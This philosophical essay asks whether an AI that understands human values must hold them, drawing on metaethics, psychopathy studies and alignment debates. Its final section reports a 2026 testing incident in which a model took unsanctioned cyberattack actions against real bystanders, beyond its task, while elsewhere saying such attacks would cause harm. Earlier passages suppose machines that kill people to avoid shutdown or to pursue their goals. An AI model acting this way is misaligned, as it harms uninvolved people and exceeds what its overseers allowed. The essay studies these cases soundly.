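After training on a few hundred examples, the language model Llama 3 scored close to native speakers on a test of Persian ritual politeness. The test could show that the model grasped the values behind the custom, but not that it held them, because it did not measure whether the model cared about the hosts and taxi drivers in the scenarios. People who conclude that anything that understands human language will share human values assume that grasping values leads to holding them.

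A person can know a culture's etiquette without holding the values behind it, since a con artist can have perfect manners. Moral values are a harder case, because some philosophers think that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong without being at least a little reluctant to do it.

### The amoralist and the anthropologist

Suppose Ruth finds a wallet with $400 and the owner's address inside. She says that keeping it would be wrong, and she is neither joking nor confused. Then she keeps it and feels no inclination to return it. Philosophers call someone like this an amoralist and disagree about whether such a person is possible.

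Internalists hold that a sincere moral judgment always brings some motivation, though other desires may outweigh it. If a friend said that eating meat was wrong and then ordered steak every night without hesitation or regret, we would doubt that she meant it. Michael Smith adds in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that motivation reliably follows a change of mind. If an argument convinces a good person that she was about to vote for the wrong party, she will normally want to vote for the other one instead.

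Externalists think judgment and motivation are separate. David Brink, for example, holds that we can imagine an amoralist without contradiction. On this view, the voter's motivation changes because she also wants to do what is right, and Ruth has no such desire.

Internalists have to explain what Ruth is doing when she calls the theft wrong. R. M. Hare thought that people like her use moral words as if in quotation marks, so that "wrong" means only "what people around here call wrong." Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who reliably names colors using a device that presses on his skin. It is debatable whether such a person has the concept of red. In Smith's version of internalism, motivation follows judgment only in people who are practically rational, so a severely depressed woman may judge that she ought to visit her mother and feel no motivation to go.

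An anthropologist is a much less controversial example. After years in a village, she may predict what the elders will call shameful as well as they can, yet feel no shame when she does those things in private. Nobody doubts that such a person could exist, because when she calls an act shameful she is reporting the villagers' judgment, not making her own. She resembles McDowell's outsider, who can learn a community's word for a virtue without admiring what its members admire.

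Even if internalism is true, it therefore doesn't show that people who understand a language share its speakers' values. It says that people who judge an act wrong *for themselves* will be motivated to avoid it. Understanding a language requires at most knowing what its speakers judge wrong, and why, which the anthropologist knows. But she has values of her own, and she may understand the villagers' shame only because she has felt ashamed of other things. Her example shows that someone can grasp a value without holding it, but not that a being with no values could grasp one.

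### Moral judgment in psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves shallow emotions, little guilt and persistent antisocial behavior. If people with the disorder judge right and wrong as others do but don't care, they may be real amoralists.

Most people, including young children, say that hitting someone would be wrong even if the rules allowed it, but that talking in class would be fine if the rules allowed it. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders and found that the psychopathic group did not draw this distinction. They tended to say that breaking a mere convention would be wrong even with permission. Blair suspected that they were trying to show they had reformed.

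Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser reached the opposite conclusion in *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care* (2010). They presented psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people with moral dilemmas in which harming someone would bring about a greater good. The psychopathic offenders showed the same pattern of judgments as the other two groups. All three judged harm that required physical contact, such as pushing a man to his death to save five others, to be less permissible than harm at a distance.

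The title goes further than the results, because the experiment measured people's judgments, not how much they cared. The groups were also small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. In 2012 Michael Koenigs and colleagues did find differences when they divided 24 psychopathic prisoners into high-anxiety and low-anxiety groups. Both groups were more willing than 24 other prisoners to approve of harm at a distance. Only the low-anxiety group was more willing to approve of direct physical harm for the greater good. But healthy people disagree about such dilemmas too, so an unusual answer doesn't prove ignorance of right and wrong.

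In 2012 Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a version of Blair's task. They told the prisoners that half of the listed acts would be wrong even if no rule forbade them, so nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they picked out those acts, though some components of the scores did. In 2018 Julia Marshall, Ashley Watts and Scott Lilienfeld combined 23 studies and found that psychopathy was only weakly related to differences in moral judgment.

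The evidence suggests that many people with psychopathy know what others consider wrong about as well as anyone. It does not show that they are amoralists, who sincerely judge acts to be wrong but are not moved by those judgments, because a prisoner who correctly calls an act wrong may only be reporting what other people think, as an anthropologist does. People with psychopathy also grew up among other people, and they care about some things, even if they don't care about their victims.

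### Bostrom's two axes

A machine might have none of the desires that even the most callous person has. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that we can infer little about what a machine will want from how intelligent it is. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence, high or low, could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

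He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Such skill can serve almost any goal, though he allows a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complex goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's thesis fits David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. If Hume was right, learning what people value would not by itself give a machine any new motive. But the thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine could have desires strong enough to override them, or it could be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

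If human-level intelligence requires language, and language requires grasping human values, a machine as intelligent as people would have to learn what people value. That knowledge would not make it the kind of mind that Bostrom says might be an exception to his orthogonality thesis. Learning that people condemn cruelty is different from grasping an objective moral fact that motivates everyone who understands it. Even if such facts exist and the machine grasped one, a stronger desire might outweigh that motivation.

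Bostrom claims only that these combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not that they are equally likely or that programmers could easily produce whichever one they chose. His thesis therefore implies that intelligent machines aren't guaranteed to share human values, but it doesn't predict what a machine that learned from human writing would want.

### Understanding an instruction and following it

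Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, criticized popular stories about machines that misread their instructions. In one, people tell a powerful machine to make them happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore argued that the story contradicts itself, because a machine clever enough to overpower humanity would also know that nobody meant this by "happy".

Rob Bensinger, who worked on AI risk, answered in 2013 that the machine might know exactly what people meant and not care. It acts on the criteria its programmers gave it. If those criteria describe happiness imperfectly, it will pursue the imperfect description, even after learning what the programmers meant. It would correct their mistake only if it already had the goal of doing what they intended.

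A defender of Loosemore proposed giving the machine that goal from the start. Programmers would give it one directive to understand English and another to obey the English instruction "be friendly." They would not have to define friendliness, because the machine would work out the details as its English improved. Bensinger thought the programmers would still have to specify what counts as following someone's real meaning, and to do so before the machine was intelligent enough to help.

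Both sides rely on something besides understanding to make a machine friendly. In the defender's proposal, the machine is friendly because it has the goal of obeying, and it uses its understanding of English only to work out how to obey. They disagree about how hard it would be to give a machine that goal.

Language models partly support Loosemore's side. Developers train a model to predict text, then train it to follow instructions. By the time they shape its behavior, it can already interpret words such as "friendly", so nobody has to define them in code. But this later training rewards behavior, and a model might behave well in training for reasons other than concern for what people want.

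Bensinger also doubted that general intelligence requires understanding people at all. He pointed out that aliens as intelligent as humans would probably fail to pass as human in conversation, just as we would fail to pass as one of them.

### Petersen's route from interpretation to ethics

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, suggests that a machine might come to hold human values by working out what its own goal means. He starts with the standard example of a machine that aims to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The machine would have to know whether staples count as paperclips, or clips 20 nanometers long, or clips in a world with no paper left to hold. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

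Hume's view seems to make it impossible for a machine to learn its final goal. Learning requires a standard for telling better answers from worse ones, and if the machine corrects its goal by some further standard, then meeting that standard was its real goal all along. Petersen replies that the standard can be coherence, or how well the machine's beliefs and possible versions of its goal fit together. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine but too formal to be a goal itself. People seem to learn final goals too, as when Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money.

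Coherence alone would not make the machine good. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants to cause as much suffering as possible. Petersen therefore adds an argument about identity. Software can copy, divide and rewrite itself, so an intelligent program would see no sharp line between its future self and a descendant. It would plan for its successors to carry on its goals. It would also see that it is a successor of its designers, so their goals help determine its own. Its designers wanted paperclips that could hold paper, and they wanted people around to use them.

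If the designer was a mad scientist seeking revenge on a boss, the machine would notice that she too was continuing projects other people had begun. It would eventually look for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks may simply be ethical reasoning.

The argument is weakest in its step from successors to predecessors. A woman whose parents had her so that someone would take over the farm can fully understand their plan and still become a dentist. Petersen could answer that she has goals of her own, whereas the machine is still finding out what its goals are. But two agents' goals can conflict without either agent being incoherent. The machine has to reconcile its goals with its designers' only if it already treats theirs as partly its own.

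Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He also makes an exception for goals simple enough to specify completely. If programmers could define a paperclip by its exact alloy, shape and size, a machine would have nothing to interpret, and people "would still be in serious trouble."

### Two senses of intelligence

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that warnings about superintelligent machines rely on two different meanings of "intelligence". The claim that AI will surpass people and escape their control concerns general intelligence, which covers everything people can do, including ethical reasoning. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal concerns only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. Müller and Cannon think that a machine better than people at ethics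 would see that it shouldn't kill everyone to make paperclips, and would change its goal. Häggström (2021) sets out their argument and replies to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose it will realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realize that keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

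Häggström agrees that such a machine could think about promises and reflect on its goals. But it can only judge whether another goal would be better by using the goal it already has. A machine whose goal is more paperclips would judge a switch to protecting ecosystems by whether it led to more paperclips, and would nearly always keep its goal. It might switch if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it took up conservation, and offered 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did, but only for the sake of paperclips.

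His answer about promises is less convincing. He says that for the Go machine "better" means winning more games, so the sentence about keeping promises is false from its point of view. But a machine that understood English would know that people don't use "better" to mean that. It could recognize that the sentence is true by their standards and still take no interest in those standards. Häggström gives a similar example. If "wrong" meant forbidden by the Ten Commandments, the machine could agree that killing everyone is wrong and carry on, because it cares about Go. It would then know human morality the way the anthropologist knows the villagers' rules.

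Häggström thinks that knowing morality would be enough to change the machine's goal only if three disputed claims were all true:

- some moral judgments are objectively true
- any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out which ones
- any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them

He doubts this combination but does not dismiss it. He admits that if it held, most of his argument would fail, including his assumption that a machine could have a stable goal such as making paperclips.

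Even then, the machine might not share human values, because the true morality might differ from what people believe. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that only the total amount of pleasure matters. A machine that learned this and acted on it might replace humans with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

### Machines that question their own values

Jilk argued that a machine would need humanlike words and concepts to keep designing more intelligent successors. He thinks such a machine would probably question its own values. He also argues from Rice's theorem that it could not be sure a successor would keep its goals. This result in computer science implies that no general method can tell, for every program, whether the program will behave in a given way. The machine might prove something about a particular successor, but it would still have to trust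 its method of proof.

A machine that wanted both to improve itself and to keep its goals would have to decide how much change to accept. Jilk thinks the machine could not use its goals to work out which parts of them mattered most, since any such guidance would already be part of those goals. It would have to reason more broadly, using concepts like ours, and might choose to oppose some of its basic drives, as people sometimes do.

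Häggström's argument suggests that a paperclip maximizer could decide more simply. It could estimate how many paperclips each possible successor would make, allow for uncertainty, and choose the one with the highest expected number, without questioning whether paperclips were worth making. Jilk's argument works better for machines that, like most people, have several goals and no fixed way to weigh them against one another.

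A machine could think about values as people do without holding any of them. Jilk acknowledges that it might ignore its own reflections, and he says his conclusions do not guarantee a good outcome for humanity.

### Language as a way to align values

Language may still help people and machines agree on values, even if understanding it does not make a machine hold them. LaCroix (2024), in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, argues that reliably aligning a machine's values with ours requires communication in language, though he says language is not sufficient. He notes that people already raise children, who are new human-level minds whose values may differ from their own, and pass on norms and goals to them largely by talking.

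His main argument treats alignment as a principal-agent problem, economists' term for what can go wrong when one party (the principal) hands a task to another (the agent). For example, an employer may not know how skilled an applicant is, and an insurer can't see how carelessly a customer drives. In one standard economic model, conflicting interests cause no trouble if the principal knows everything the agent knows, because she can write a contract that makes the agent do exactly what she would have done herself.

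Shared interests are not enough either. Suppose one player picks a number and both win a prize if the other guesses it. They want the same thing but will usually fail, because the guesser lacks information. LaCroix concludes that misalignment is mainly a problem of missing information. Language is the best way to supply that information because speakers can combine words to be as specific as they like.

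He also considers machines that learn what people want by watching what they do. Many sets of desires could explain the same behavior, just as all the sums that the woman in Kripke's puzzle had done so far fit both plus and quus. Someone who takes the stairs may want exercise or may be afraid of elevators, and asking them is a quicker way to find out which than watching them for a month.

This is a good argument that language helps, but it depends on the speakers being honest. An agent with different aims can also use language to mislead, and greater fluency makes it better at misleading. The result about contracts doesn't fully answer this worry, because it assumes the principal already has the agent's private information and can offer terms the agent cares about. A machine that wanted nothing people could give or withhold would have no reason to honor the contract. Communication therefore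 seems to work best between parties whose values already overlap somewhat.

LaCroix doubts that language models can provide the communication he has in mind, because he thinks they lack any understanding of the text they produce. Llama 3's progress with Persian politeness is evidence against such a broad claim. His argument requires only what he calls functional understanding, which depends on what a system can do with language.

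### A case from 2026

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5, a language model made by Anthropic. In some runs, the model went beyond its task and acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reported that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

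Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and asked the model about what it was doing. The model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

These results show that a model can answer questions about harm correctly and still not act on its answers. Someone who checked only the answers could have concluded that the model would leave bystanders alone. Two smaller models showed a similar gap in the test of cultural taboos.

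It is less clear that the model knew it was doing harm and didn't care. During the task, it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, though Järviniemi and colleagues found its justifications invalid. If it believed this, it was wrong about the facts rather than indifferent to people. But that belief does not fit its answers to direct questions, unless it judged the situation differently during the task.

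The model may also have had the relevant knowledge and failed to use it. A long technical task draws attention away from harm that a direct question would bring up. People have similar lapses and sometimes do what they sincerely think is wrong, so a single act seldom proves that someone doesn't hold a value.

The test conditions also limit what the case shows about ordinary use. Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and that the safeguards for its generally released models were off. Researchers could test the explanation about attention by having the model assess the harm just before each action. If the model then stopped, it had probably failed to apply what it knew earlier. If it continued while still saying that the action would harm real people, indifference would be a more likely explanation.
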